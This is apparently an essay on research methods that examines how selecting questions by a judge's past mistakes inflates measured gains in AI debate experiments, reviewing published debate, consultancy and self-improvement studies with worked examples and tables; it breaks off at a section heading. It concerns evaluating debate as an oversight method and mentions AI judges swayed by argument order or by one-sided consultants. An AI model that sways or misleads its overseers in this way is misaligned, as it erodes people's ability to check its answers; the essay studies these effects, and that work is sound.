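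A judge with no randomness will fail the same questions every time it gets the same prompt, so its score on them can't regress to the mean under that prompt. But the debate condition uses a different prompt, so the team still needs to know how some other change to the prompt would have affected the judge's answers.

The simplest check is to reword the question several times and average the results. Swapping the two answers takes less work but gives only one other version of the question. Swapping is especially useful when a judge picks the first option whenever it is unsure, because it will get those questions right in exactly one of the two orders. Keeping only questions the judge gets wrong in both orders would therefore remove all of them.

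A new wording may also be clearer than the original. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that their paired prompts used the same labels and didn't reverse the question, but they did not independently check that both prompts in a pair asked for the same judgement. A team can test for this by running both wordings on the unfiltered set. If the two wordings give the same accuracy there, but the new one gives higher accuracy on the retained questions, selection is the likely explanation.

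### Building a sham debate

Adding a debate transcript changes a prompt far more than rewording does. The closest control is a sham debate, which looks like a debate but carries no information about the right answer.

To build a debate transcript without relevant arguments, a team would keep the judge's instructions, the speakers' names, the number of rounds and the answer format from the real debate. It would replace the arguments with text of the same length that has no bearing on the question. That text could come from a real debate about another question, with references to that question's answers changed to "my answer" and "my opponent's answer". This keeps the confident tone and, in a QuALITY experiment, the quotations, though they would come from the wrong story. The team should show each transcript twice, with the speakers' sides swapped, so that a more persuasive speaker supports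 the right answer exactly as often as the wrong one.

In a sham debate, length has to match for each speaker as well as overall. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments, so they asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments under 70 or over 150. A sham debate with one long and one short speaker would push the judge towards one side.

A sham transcript can also leak information about the right answer. If a team asks a model to write vague arguments for both answers, the model may know which is right and defend it slightly better. The team can prevent this by having the text written without access to the question. To check for a leak, the team can give the judge the sham transcript and the two answers without the question, then compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy when it sees only the answers.

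The opposite problem is a sham transcript so obviously irrelevant that the judge ignores it or refuses to choose. Human judges may get annoyed and stop trying. The sham would then affect the judge differently from a real debate, which could make the artifact look too small or too large. A sham might also truly improve a model judge's accuracy by prompting it to reason for longer. Running the sham on the full question set also helps separate this effect from the artifact, because longer reasoning should raise accuracy there as well, while a pure selection artifact should not.

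### Averaging several votes

In their debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues reduced the noise by asking the judge for eight independent votes on each solution. If six votes favoured the debater who had proposed the solution, that debater received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. When the judge is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote is 50 percentage points away from the true probability of 50%. The average of eight votes has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

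Kenton and colleagues averaged votes to give the debaters a steadier training signal, but averaging would also improve a filter. Suppose the team in the running example collects eight no-debate votes per question and keeps only the questions with at most two correct votes. About 250 questions remain, and their recorded score is 12%, while their expected score on new votes is 19%. The artifact shrinks from 34 points to about 7, mainly because the filter now drops most of the coin-toss questions.

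Reducing the votes to a single majority verdict wastes some of this information. Majority voting raises accuracy on questions the judge usually gets right and lowers it on questions the judge usually gets wrong, but if the judge is equally likely to be right or wrong, so is the majority, however many votes the team collects. Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough, on average, for the majority to match the verdict from 50 votes 95% of the time, though even 50 were not enough for the least stable comparisons.

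Averaging also removes only the noise that differs between votes. If a judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its eight votes will be identical, so the team would have to vary the wording and the order of the answers from one vote to the next.

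## Which published debate results are exposed to the problem?

A debate experiment is fully exposed if the same wrong answers from the judge are used both to select the questions and to score the judge without debate. None of the experiments below does this in its main comparison. The researchers either filtered questions using other people's mistakes or didn't filter on mistakes at all, and most measured the judge's unaided accuracy separately. Selection can still distort some secondary results, including scores split by the judge's first answer and a comparison between people and the AI model advising them.

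### Questions that hurried readers got wrong

Khan and colleagues chose their QuALITY questions with five rules, all based on work by the people who built and checked the dataset. They kept a question only if:

- every annotator who read the story without a time limit chose the right answer;
- fewer than half of the annotators with 45 seconds did;
- every unhurried annotator called the question answerable and unambiguous;
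- the unhurried annotators gave it an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the story a reader needs;
- the question writer's answer matched the one the annotators voted for.

Chance affects which questions pass the 45-second rule. Suppose 60% of hurried readers would get a certain question right. If five of them try it, there is a 32% chance that at most two will answer correctly, in which case the question passes. The hurried readers' recorded score on the retained questions therefore underestimates their true accuracy on those questions and would make a bad baseline for any comparison.

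The AI judges' 48% baseline came from separate answers that played no part in the filtering, so the filter can't explain the rise to 76% with debate. Guessing would also give about 48%, so if the baseline had instead been the judges' 0% on the answers used for filtering, accuracy could have risen to about 50% without any debate.

The human comparison is a little less clean because the 60% baseline comes from 480 judgments on 24 questions, while the 88% debate score comes from a different batch of 47. Both batches passed the same five rules, but one may have been easier. Even in the most extreme case, where everyone gives the same answer to any given question, the baseline would have a standard error of about 10 points, compared with a gap of 28 points. Accuracy also stayed between 86% and 92% in trials with GPT-4 debaters on other batches, so differences between batches probably explain little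 of the gain.

Luck could also have affected the result through the choice of judges and debate format. The team kept 21 of 30 people as judges because they agreed with each other and explained their decisions well, without checking whether their answers were right. It tried different prompts and debaters in seven smaller experiments, then ran the final version on new questions. Reporting the highest score from the smaller experiments instead would have included some good luck in the result.

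Michael and colleagues also drew on the HARD subset, and dropped any question that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. Each judge gave a probability for each answer before the debaters said anything, and these estimates served as the baseline in place of a separate group of judges answering without debate. The estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and the researchers did not use them to discard questions. The 84% accuracy after debates between people is a real improvement on that starting point, which was near chance.

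The comparison with consultancy, where judges were right 74% of the time, has a different weakness. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy condition in June, and the participants changed over those months. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies.

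The two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, but picking out judges by their results favors lucky ones. Someone whose true accuracy is 90% has about a 15% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, so one or two perfect records among 19 participants would not be surprising. These two judges may well be better than the rest, but they would probably make some mistakes in their next 36 debates.

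Researchers at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories and tested them on 500 randomly selected questions. A judge that saw neither the story nor any arguments got about 67% right. With arguments, the judge scored 73% before training and 78% after it. Here too, the baseline comes from separate answers to the same questions. The 67% baseline is much higher than Khan and colleagues' 48%, but the two experiments used different judge models and selected questions differently, so a baseline from one QuALITY experiment can't be used for another.

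### Lucky successes and the expert ceiling

The rule that every unhurried reader must answer correctly is the reverse of a failure filter, because it keeps questions that people got right. It matters for the expert ceiling, which is the accuracy of people or models that have read the whole story. Researchers use this ceiling to measure how much of the possible improvement a debate achieves.

A question that 80% of careful readers would get right has a 51% chance of passing if three readers check it and a 33% chance if five do, because all of them must get it right. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from the part of QuALITY with three unhurried readers per question and the rest from the part with five. Those readers have a recorded score of 100% on the questions that pass, by design, but new readers would get some of them wrong.

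Neither team treated 100% as the ceiling. Khan and colleagues cited the 89% that unhurried annotators had scored on the whole HARD subset, and called it a lower bound because their own rules for selecting questions were stricter. This reasoning is sound, because keeping only the questions that everyone got right raises the expected score of new readers, though usually not to 100%.

Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had the story in front of them, how sure they were that the official answer was correct. The debaters called the answer ambiguous about 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong about 3% of the time, even though every annotator who worked without a time limit had chosen it. The team used these ratings to estimate an accuracy ceiling of about 92.5%. Khan and colleagues measured the ceiling directly for AI judges by giving the full text to a judge, which also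 scored 92.5%.

The choice of ceiling can change how good debate looks. Khan and colleagues report a measure called performance gap recovered, which is

(accuracy with debate − accuracy without) / (expert accuracy − accuracy without).

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. That recovers 97% of the gap between the judges' original accuracy and the experts' if experts would score 89%, 86% of it if they would score 92.5%, and 70% if they would score 100%. Selecting questions that experts got right by luck therefore makes debate look worse by this measure, whereas selecting questions that the judge got wrong by bad luck makes it look better. An experiment that did both could have errors in each direction, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

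### Splitting results by the first answer

A team that keeps every question can still reintroduce the problem in its analysis. If it reports only how judges did on the questions they first got wrong, a useless debate will seem to correct mistakes, just as it would if the team had discarded the other questions at the start.

Carro and colleagues report enough detail to see how this would work with real people. They collected 507 human judgments, but their main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of them. Another 80 people took part in a consultancy instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two further groups read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people, and its last row combines the three groups that read a debate.

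| Condition | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41% → 58% |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51% → 49% |
| Debate, all three groups | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 48% → 59% |

Among people who were wrong at first, consultancy did slightly better than debate, although it brought no improvement overall. If the researchers had kept only those people's results, they would have concluded that consultancy corrected 41% of mistakes and that debate was no better. Debate's advantage was among people who were right at first, whose results this filter would remove. Few of them abandoned their answer after a debate, but nearly half did after a consultancy.

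Consultancy differs from a second attempt without help because a consultant who defends the right answer may persuade people for good reasons. Still, these numbers suggest that keeping only questions the judge got wrong favours anything that gets judges to change their minds, whether or not it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The main debate group also started unusually low. Across the human experiments, unaided accuracy averaged 48.5%, and the other four groups all started above 50%. Nobody picked the main group for its low start, but with 92 people a shortfall of seven points can easily happen by chance, so some of the later gain may be regression to the mean. Combining all three debate groups reduces this problem and lowers the gain from 16 points to 10. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of what debate did for these judges.

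Comparing only the final scores avoids the problem of the low starting scores. The main debate group finished at 57.6% and the consultancy group at 48.8%. That difference of about nine points favours debate, but groups of this size would often differ by as much through chance. The study had no group that answered twice without a debate or consultancy in between.

### Beliefs that people already had

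Carro and colleagues also divided people by what they believed before the experiment, using a separate, more general question. For example, they first asked whether humans had developed supersonic aircraft, then asked about American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s. Only the second answer counted towards accuracy. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people with the true general belief and from 20% to 44% among people with the false one.

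Splitting people by their general belief is safer than splitting them by the specific answer researchers later measure again, because accidentally picking the wrong general belief doesn't automatically make someone's specific answer wrong. But the two answers are related, and matched in about 67% of cases. People also gave them in the same sitting, so a careless reading or a passing hunch could affect both. If so, the group with the false belief would start a little too low and improve on its own.

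The consultancy group offers a rough check. Its members with the false general belief went from 12 of 32 correct to 11 of 32, so the split did not produce a rise there. But they started at 38% correct, compared with 20% in the debate group, so they had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues treat the difference between the two belief groups as descriptive, because neither group's change is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

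The researchers kept the two belief groups roughly equal in size, in some cases by randomly discarding responses from the larger one. This can change the sample's starting accuracy by changing the mix of people, but it shouldn't create a rise in accuracy after debate, because it doesn't depend on whether a given answer was right.

Splitting people by confidence is even less risky. People who guess don't know whether they guessed right, so the split doesn't gather the unlucky guesses in one group. Those who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

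### Beliefs that researchers gave to AI judges

The AI judges in this experiment already knew most of the facts, so to get some that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote either the true or the false general belief into the model's instructions. With the human judges, they had only measured beliefs, not induced them.

The researchers assigned each AI judge its belief, so no judge ended up in the false-belief group through an unlucky answer. If a judge answered again with the same instructions and no debate, its score should stay about the same on average, however low it was. The table shows how the scores actually changed.

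| Judge and condition | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, debate | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, debate | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 after consultancy and Llama 3.1 8B after debate both moved towards 50% from either side. This shift must have a cause other than regression to the mean, despite looking the same, because luck didn't put the judges in their groups. A consultant that argues for each answer equally often will pull both groups towards the middle if the judge tends to accept whatever it reads. Any long text might also weaken the effect of the original instructions, and a sham debate could test this second explanation.

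Whatever the cause, looking only at the judges that started out wrong would be a mistake. Llama gained about 7 points in that group and lost 11 in the other, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are more encouraging because it improved in both groups. Its overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, which drift towards chance can't explain. After debate, Claude moved further towards whichever belief it had been given.

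The order of the arguments had a large effect on the smaller models. With no induced belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. When the researchers compared Claude with the smaller models under induced beliefs, Claude showed no such effect.

When Carro and colleagues gave Llama the true belief, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 86.5% with the right argument first and fell to 53.5% with it second. They ran both orders and averaged the results, but a team that tested only one order could have concluded either that debate helps or that it hurts. A fresh baseline wouldn't have revealed this problem, because a judge that answers without a debate reads no arguments.

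### An adviser that changes its answer

Recchia and colleagues split their results by whether the adviser's own answer was right. Before their first experiment, they asked the adviser, GPT-3.5, each question directly and recorded its guess. Each participant then got three questions the model had guessed right and one it had guessed wrong. A random half of the participants read an argument for each answer before chatting with the model.

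The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But on questions where the model's guess was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better than people who hadn't. This analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main tests. Regression to the mean shouldn't explain the difference, though, because both groups faced the same kind of selected questions, and any change in the model's answers should have affected them equally.

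The likelier explanation is that people who read both arguments trusted the model less. The conversation typically raised the odds they gave its guess about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. Trusting the model less helps when it is wrong but can hurt when it is right. The researchers checked whether the arguments made people better at telling when the model was right, and found no significant effect. A study that used only the model's mistakes would have missed this and mistaken general distrust for better judgment.

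Regression did affect the model's answers. Participants answered correctly in 72 conversations where the model's recorded guess was wrong. In 20 of those, the model now supported the right answer and didn't clearly contradict itself later, so participants could have succeeded just by believing it. The researchers attribute the change to differences in how people phrased the question and to randomness in the model's answers, so these 20 conversations are poor evidence that people can catch a model's errors.

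The same instability weakens a more prominent result, that people with access to the model scored 71% and the model alone scored 75%. The 75% comes from the guesses used to choose each participant's questions, three that the model got right and one that it got wrong. Nobody tested the model again for this comparison. Suppose it would change its answer on a tenth of the questions it got right and a tenth of those it got wrong. It would lose 7.5 points and gain 2.5, for a new score of 70%, about level with the people's 71%.

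The model's new score could also be higher than 75% if its wrong guesses became right much more often than its right guesses became wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people did worse than the model. Comparing people who read the arguments with people who didn't avoids this problem, because it doesn't use the model's recorded score.

### Hard questions without a failure filter

Elasky and colleagues looked for hard datasets but did not remove individual problems that their judges could solve. For programming, they sampled 1,000 problems from the CodeContests+ dataset and used 976 after dropping those that ran out of time. For logic, they used all 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. They also left out problems on which a model repeatedly exceeded its output limit, but these made up less than 5% of any dataset.

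They compared debate with consultancy on the same problems, using only those with a valid result in every format. They measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised it by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs. A selection artifact can't explain these gains, because a judge's earlier failures didn't determine which problems it saw.

They also found that debate helped mainly with wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judges' F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong solutions and by 4 to 7 points for right ones. Splitting the results this way doesn't create the same risk, because tests or an answer key decided which solutions were wrong, not the judge's first verdict. A solution's correctness also stays the same while the judge reads the debate, whereas GPT-3.5's answer could change between its recorded guess and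 its conversation with a participant.

An average over the three successful pairs alone still warrants some caution, because pairs that happen to do well in one experiment are likely to do a little less well in the next. Elasky and colleagues report all five results, so readers don't have to rely on the best three.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had judges answer directly as a separate condition, so their comparison of debate with unaided answers isn't limited to questions the judges had already got wrong.

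The main result of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers all its debate sessions, so lucky and unlucky first answers should roughly cancel out. The study also reports separate results for people with mainstream and sceptical beliefs, which need the same care as the results for Carro and colleagues' belief groups.

### Has anyone made the full mistake?

Research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers, has had a very similar problem. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues criticized some earlier experiments for using the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. The model got another try at its wrong answers but couldn't change its right ones. When Huang and colleagues took away the answer key, the models no longer improved, and some got worse.

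This procedure can mislead readers even when the reported score covers every question. In the running example, the judge gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If it retries only the 400 it got wrong, it gets another 137 right and its accuracy rises from 60% to 73.7%. The starting score is accurate and the researchers haven't discarded any questions, but the whole rise comes from retrying only the wrong answers. The judge couldn't do this in real use because nobody would know which answers were wrong.

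A debate between copies of one model would have the same flaw if researchers held debates only on questions the model had missed and kept its other answers unchanged. Khan and colleagues avoided this when they had GPT-4 debate itself by comparing overall accuracy. If anything, their comparison was slightly unfair to debate, because they set it against the best of several other methods, and the best of several noisy scores usually includes some good luck.

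They did select on failure in one smaller experiment, which put earlier debates into AI judges' prompts as examples. They tried using only debates that human judges had decided wrongly, expecting these harder examples to be more useful. With up to four in the prompt, the harder examples worked about as well as ordinary ones, and with more than four they worked worse for GPT-4-Turbo. This created no selection artifact in the scores, because the wrong decisions determined which examples the judge read, not which questions it answered.

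None of these studies is a clear case of a debate experiment that kept only the questions its own judge got wrong and then used the resulting 0% accuracy as the baseline. The table lists each study's most reliable comparisons and those that need more care. The last row covers self-correction, not debate.

| Study | What determined the questions or groups | Score without debate | Safer comparison | Comparison that needs care |
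|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Dataset annotators' answers and ratings | Measured separately, on 24 other questions for people | Judges with and without debate | Share of the gap to experts, if experts count as 100% |
| Michael and colleagues | Dataset annotators' answers and ratings | Judges' own probabilities before each debate | Accuracy after debate against a start near 50% | Perfect records of the best judges |
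| Carro and colleagues, people | General beliefs, measured beforehand | Each person's first answer | Everyone who read a debate, alongside consultancy | Only people who were wrong at first |
| Carro and colleagues, AI judges | Beliefs written into the instructions | First answer under the same instructions | Both belief groups and both argument orders together | One belief group or one order alone |
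| Recchia and colleagues | The model's recorded guesses | People's first answers; the model's old score | People with and without the two arguments | People against the model's 75% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Hard datasets, with no failure filter | Consultancy as the main comparison | Debate and consultancy on the same problems | Average gain of the three successful pairs |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Nine tasks | Direct answers as a separate condition | Debate against direct answers | Debate against consultancy alone |
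| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Disputed factual claims | Each person's first answer | Change across all sessions | Change within one belief group |
| Huang and colleagues, on earlier self-correction work | Answers known to be wrong | The model's first answers | Revision without the answer key | Revision of wrong answers only |

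## Does measuring a fresh baseline solve the problem?

A team that wants to study only the questions its judge got wrong can still make a fair comparison, as long as it asks the judge those questions again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the judge every question without a debate and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Discard all the answers from this filtering run.
3. Collect new answers to the retained questions, both with and without a debate.
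4. Compare the new answers with each other.

The new no-debate answers are the fresh baseline. In the running example, the judge would score about 34% both on these answers and after a useless debate, so the team would correctly find no gain.

Measuring a fresh baseline works because getting a question wrong once doesn't change the judge's chance of getting it right next time. The filter determines which questions are in the experiment, but the judge answers the same questions in the baseline and debate conditions.

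A fresh baseline works only if it excludes the answers used for filtering. Averaging the filtering run with the new answers to get a more precise baseline would give about 17% and bring back half of the artifact. The judge also has to produce new answers rather than repeat the old ones. Software that reuses a model's stored replies would repeat every mistake. So would a judge that always answers the same prompt in the same way, so such a judge needs reworded prompts. The procedure suits AI judges better than human ones because people remember questions.

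Comparing debate with consultancy avoids this bias for the same reason, provided the team measures both after filtering. Suppose the judge scores 48% after debates and 40% after consultancies on the same retained questions. Selection can't explain the eight-point difference because it affects both scores equally. The team still needs a fresh baseline because debate can beat consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided answers.

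### Precision and cross-fitting

With one new answer to each of the 400 retained questions, the fresh baseline has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The gain is less certain because it is the difference between two noisy scores, and for a useless debate in the running example its standard error would be 2.9 points. Asking the judge each question eight times without a debate would cut the gain's standard error to 2.2 points. Further no-debate answers would help very little, because most of the remaining noise comes from the single answer after each debate.

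Cross-fitting uses the filtering answers to measure the baseline without bringing the bias back, because each calculation filters with one set of answers and scores with another. The team asks the judge all 1,000 questions twice to get answer sets A and B. It keeps the questions the judge got wrong in A and scores the judge on them using B. Then it swaps the roles, keeping the questions that were wrong in B and scoring the judge using A. The baseline is the average of the two scores.

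The debates have to cover every question that either filter keeps. In the running example, that is about 537 questions, of which the judge got 263 wrong both times and 274 wrong only once. The team calculates the debate score separately for each filter and averages the two scores, so the 263 questions count twice.

Averaging the two measurements reduces the baseline's standard error from 2.4 points to about 1.9. Two independent measurements would reduce it to 1.7, but these two share the questions the judge got wrong twice. A team that has no answers yet could instead filter once and collect the other 1,000 no-debate answers on the 400 retained questions, two or three per question. This would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points and require only 400 debates. Cross-fitting makes more sense for a team that already has two complete sets of answers.

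Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use a related method to choose among prompts. They split the test questions into two parts, use one to weight the prompts and the other to measure the result, then average over many such splits. A failure filter selects the questions themselves, so it has to split the answers to each question instead. Their way of estimating uncertainty would still work here. They randomly reweight whole questions, which accounts for each question's effect on both the selection and the measurement. With cross-fitting, treating the two scores as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

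### Fresh measurements in other experiments

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the same problem in studying whether language models can improve themselves. The study gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight attempts at each of 10,999 mathematics problems and kept 1,163 that the model had solved about half the time. The mean solve rate on those problems was 0.522 in the original eight attempts and 0.552 in 128 new attempts per problem. The study used only the second rate as the baseline for judging later training, so the three-point rise could not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

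The rise was small partly because they excluded problems at both extremes. A debate team could do the same by asking its judge each question eight times and keeping those it answers correctly two to six times. In the running example, this would leave about 432 questions, with a recorded score of 49.3% and an expected new score of 48.9%. The scores are close because the easy questions that get in through bad luck nearly balance the hard ones that get in through good luck. But the team would lose about 163 of the 200 questions on which the judge is usually wrong, and those may be the ones it most wants to study.

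Xu and colleagues also examined a measure that is much more like a failure filter. It counts a problem as newly solvable if the model failed all 128 attempts before training and succeeded in at least one of 128 attempts afterwards. To test the measure, they ran the untrained model twice on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first run, then solved seven of them exactly once each in the second. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, an average of about 18% of the problems it had always failed in the first run counted as newly solvable.

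Every training method would have seemed to teach the model something if its score had been compared with zero. Two methods that trained the model on its own answers scored between 17% and 36%, but the untrained model had scored between 0% and 36% against itself. Only training on solutions from a stronger model scored clearly above that range, at 55% to 67%.

Requiring two successes instead of one left a false-gain rate of 5.8% over all 110 comparisons, although it removed all seven false gains in the first comparison. A single fresh measurement can therefore mislead by chance, so it is worth repeating. The team needed no extra tests to do this, because each of its experiments had begun by testing the same untrained model, and it could pool eleven of these tests. A debate team that runs several conditions with one judge could pool its no-debate answers in the same way, as long as it left out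 the filtering run.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied selection in the opposite direction. Their models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a small set of questions. Good luck helps a version win, so the winning score is usually too high. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. In one experiment, a model sorted bank customers' messages by topic, starting from an instruction that was already good. The reported gain averaged 14.1 points, but the model's real accuracy had not changed.

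Hu and Tang then scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that had not been used in the selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, for about a tenth of the cost of the original evaluations. The remaining error is still as large as a typical gain, however, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. Debate teams face a similar limit, since with only 64 retained questions like those in the running example, the gain over a fresh baseline would have a standard error of more than 7 points.

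Some researchers also separate selection from measurement when they choose whole datasets. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which examines how answers change when companies update their models, screened eleven benchmarks by asking three models 30 questions from each benchmark, ten times. The team used these answers only to choose three benchmarks, not in the main analysis.

### Questions the judge already knew

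A fresh baseline gives a fair estimate of debate's effect on the retained questions. The effect on all the original questions may be quite different, because the filter removes most of the questions where debate could do harm.

Suppose debate in the running example makes the judge better at hard questions and worse at easy ones. The solve probabilities change from 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3.

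| Solve probability without debate | With debate | Change in right answers, all 1,000 questions | Change in right answers, 400 retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | −40 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +40 | +20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | +40 | +36 |
| All | | +40 | +54 |

On the retained questions, the judge scores 47.75% after debate. That is an apparent gain of 47.75 points over the 0% from the filtering run, but a gain of 13.5 points over the fresh baseline of 34.25%. Over all 1,000 questions, accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, a gain of 4 points.

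The 13.5-point gain is correct for those 400 questions. But with debate, the judge gets 40 fewer easy questions right, and the filter keeps only two of those losses, while it keeps 36 of the 40 gains on the hardest questions. If debate lowered the judge's chance of answering an easy question correctly to 0.75 instead of 0.85, overall accuracy would not improve, but the gain on the retained questions would still be 13 points.

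The result on retained questions helps show whether debate can ever correct this judge's mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how well debate would work for supervision, where nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

Results from Carro and colleagues show that accuracy can rise on the filtered questions while falling overall. Their published percentages for Claude Sonnet 4, judging without an induced belief, correspond to 28 wrong and 162 right answers before debate. Debate corrected five of the wrong answers and overturned 17 of the right ones. An experiment that kept only the 28 mistakes would have shown a rise from 0% to 18%, while overall accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. A fresh baseline might not have helped much, because the team ran this judge at temperature 0 and it would probably have repeated most of its mistakes if given the same prompt again.

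Gemma 3 4B fell further, from 72.3% to 47.5%, a statistically significant drop. Consultancy corrected seven of Claude's 30 wrong answers and overturned 22 of its 162 right ones. As with the human judges, it would have looked slightly better than debate if only the wrong answers had been counted. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that people made fewer harmful changes of mind after debate than after consultancy. Keeping only the questions the judge got wrong would mostly hide that advantage.

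Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they measured how much self-training damaged a model's existing abilities. They had predicted more damage where the model's training answers were less reliable. In one experiment, the model trained on its most common answers to the AIME problems, less than a third of which were right. Yet it lost none of the problems it could already solve, because there were only eight of them. On the 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the model lost 88 to 106 after self-training, compared with about eight that would have seemed lost by chance.

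A research team can check whether debate lowers the judge's accuracy on the dropped questions by also running debates on a random sample of them. In the running example, the judge would score about 77% on the 600 dropped questions without debate and 75% with it. Weighting the 13.5-point gain on the kept questions and the 2.3-point loss on the dropped ones by the size of each set gives a gain of 0.4 × 13.5 − 0.6 × 2.3, or about 4 points overall.

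With a small sample of the dropped questions, the team could detect only serious harm. If it debated all 400 retained questions and 100 dropped ones, its estimate of the overall gain would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the gain. Debating 500 questions chosen at random from the original set would reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points. A team that mainly wants to know whether debate helps overall is therefore better off not filtering.

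### Wrong answer keys

A fresh baseline doesn't help with questions whose official answer is wrong, and keeping only the judge's mistakes selects for such questions. When the judge picks the true answer to one of them, the grader marks it as a mistake, so the question stays in the set.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 two-choice questions, or 3%, have a wrong key. Debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues thought the key was probably or definitely wrong for the same share of their QuALITY questions. Suppose also that the judge picks the true answer 90% of the time, whether or not the key is correct. The judge then answers 97 of the 970 correctly keyed questions wrong, and is marked wrong on 27 of the other 30 despite picking the true answer. The filter keeps these 124 questions, about 22% of which have a wrong key.

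On those 27 questions, a debate that leads the judge to the truth lowers the judge's score. If the judge has a 90% chance of choosing the true answer on every question and debate raises this to 100%, the real gain is 10 points. On the full set, the team would measure a gain of 9.4 points. On the retained questions, the judge would score 72.6% on the fresh baseline and 78.2% after debate, a gain of 5.6 points.

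The problem gets worse as the judge improves. A judge that picks the true answer 97% of the time would miss about 29 questions with correct keys and be marked wrong on about 29 others because their keys are wrong. Half of the retained questions would then have wrong keys, and a debate that made the judge right every time would show no gain.

Requiring several failures makes the retained questions harder, but it can also raise the share with wrong answer keys. If 3% of the keys in the running example were wrong, spread evenly across difficulty levels, about 4% of the retained questions would have wrong keys after one failure and nearly 10% after ten. The share rises because repeated testing tends to remove questions on which the judge is guessing, but keeps those with a wrong key when the judge knows the true answer.

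Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, may be a large-scale example of this. Its makers accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked 321 of its chemistry and biology questions with an AI system and outside experts, and found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, attributes the high error rate to the way the makers selected questions. Hasty checking probably contributed too, since reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later did its own checks and estimated the error rate at 18%, which could still noticeably distort a debate experiment.

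Agreement between models can help find the bad questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and found 107 that all of them missed. It describes three where the models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. One referred to a figure that wasn't in the dataset, and another had a garbled official answer. No doctor independently checked the questions, so the errors are only suspected. Models can also share a false belief, which would produce the same pattern.

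Someone therefore has to check the suspicious questions by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, did this for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The researchers found two wrong answer keys in a 28-question school exam and none in two other exams. Most of the remaining questions were difficult or depended on an image or on another question. Debate researchers who discarded every question their models failed would also lose the difficult ones.

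The team should do this check before running any debates, so that the debate results can't influence which keys it corrects. It would also help to mix in some questions the judge got right and not tell the reviewers which are which. Otherwise the reviewers would know that the judge had disagreed with every key they saw, and might be too ready to find fault with the hard questions.

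## Does it help to filter with one judge and evaluate with another?

To avoid selecting questions based on the evaluating judge's own chance errors, a team can have one judge (A) choose the questions and another (B) decide the debates. A answers every question without a debate, and B then judges debates on the ones A got wrong. This removes the selection artifact only if the team also measures B's accuracy on those questions without a debate. Comparing B's debate score with A's 0% on them can exaggerate the gain even more than using one judge throughout.

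### How well B does on A's mistakes

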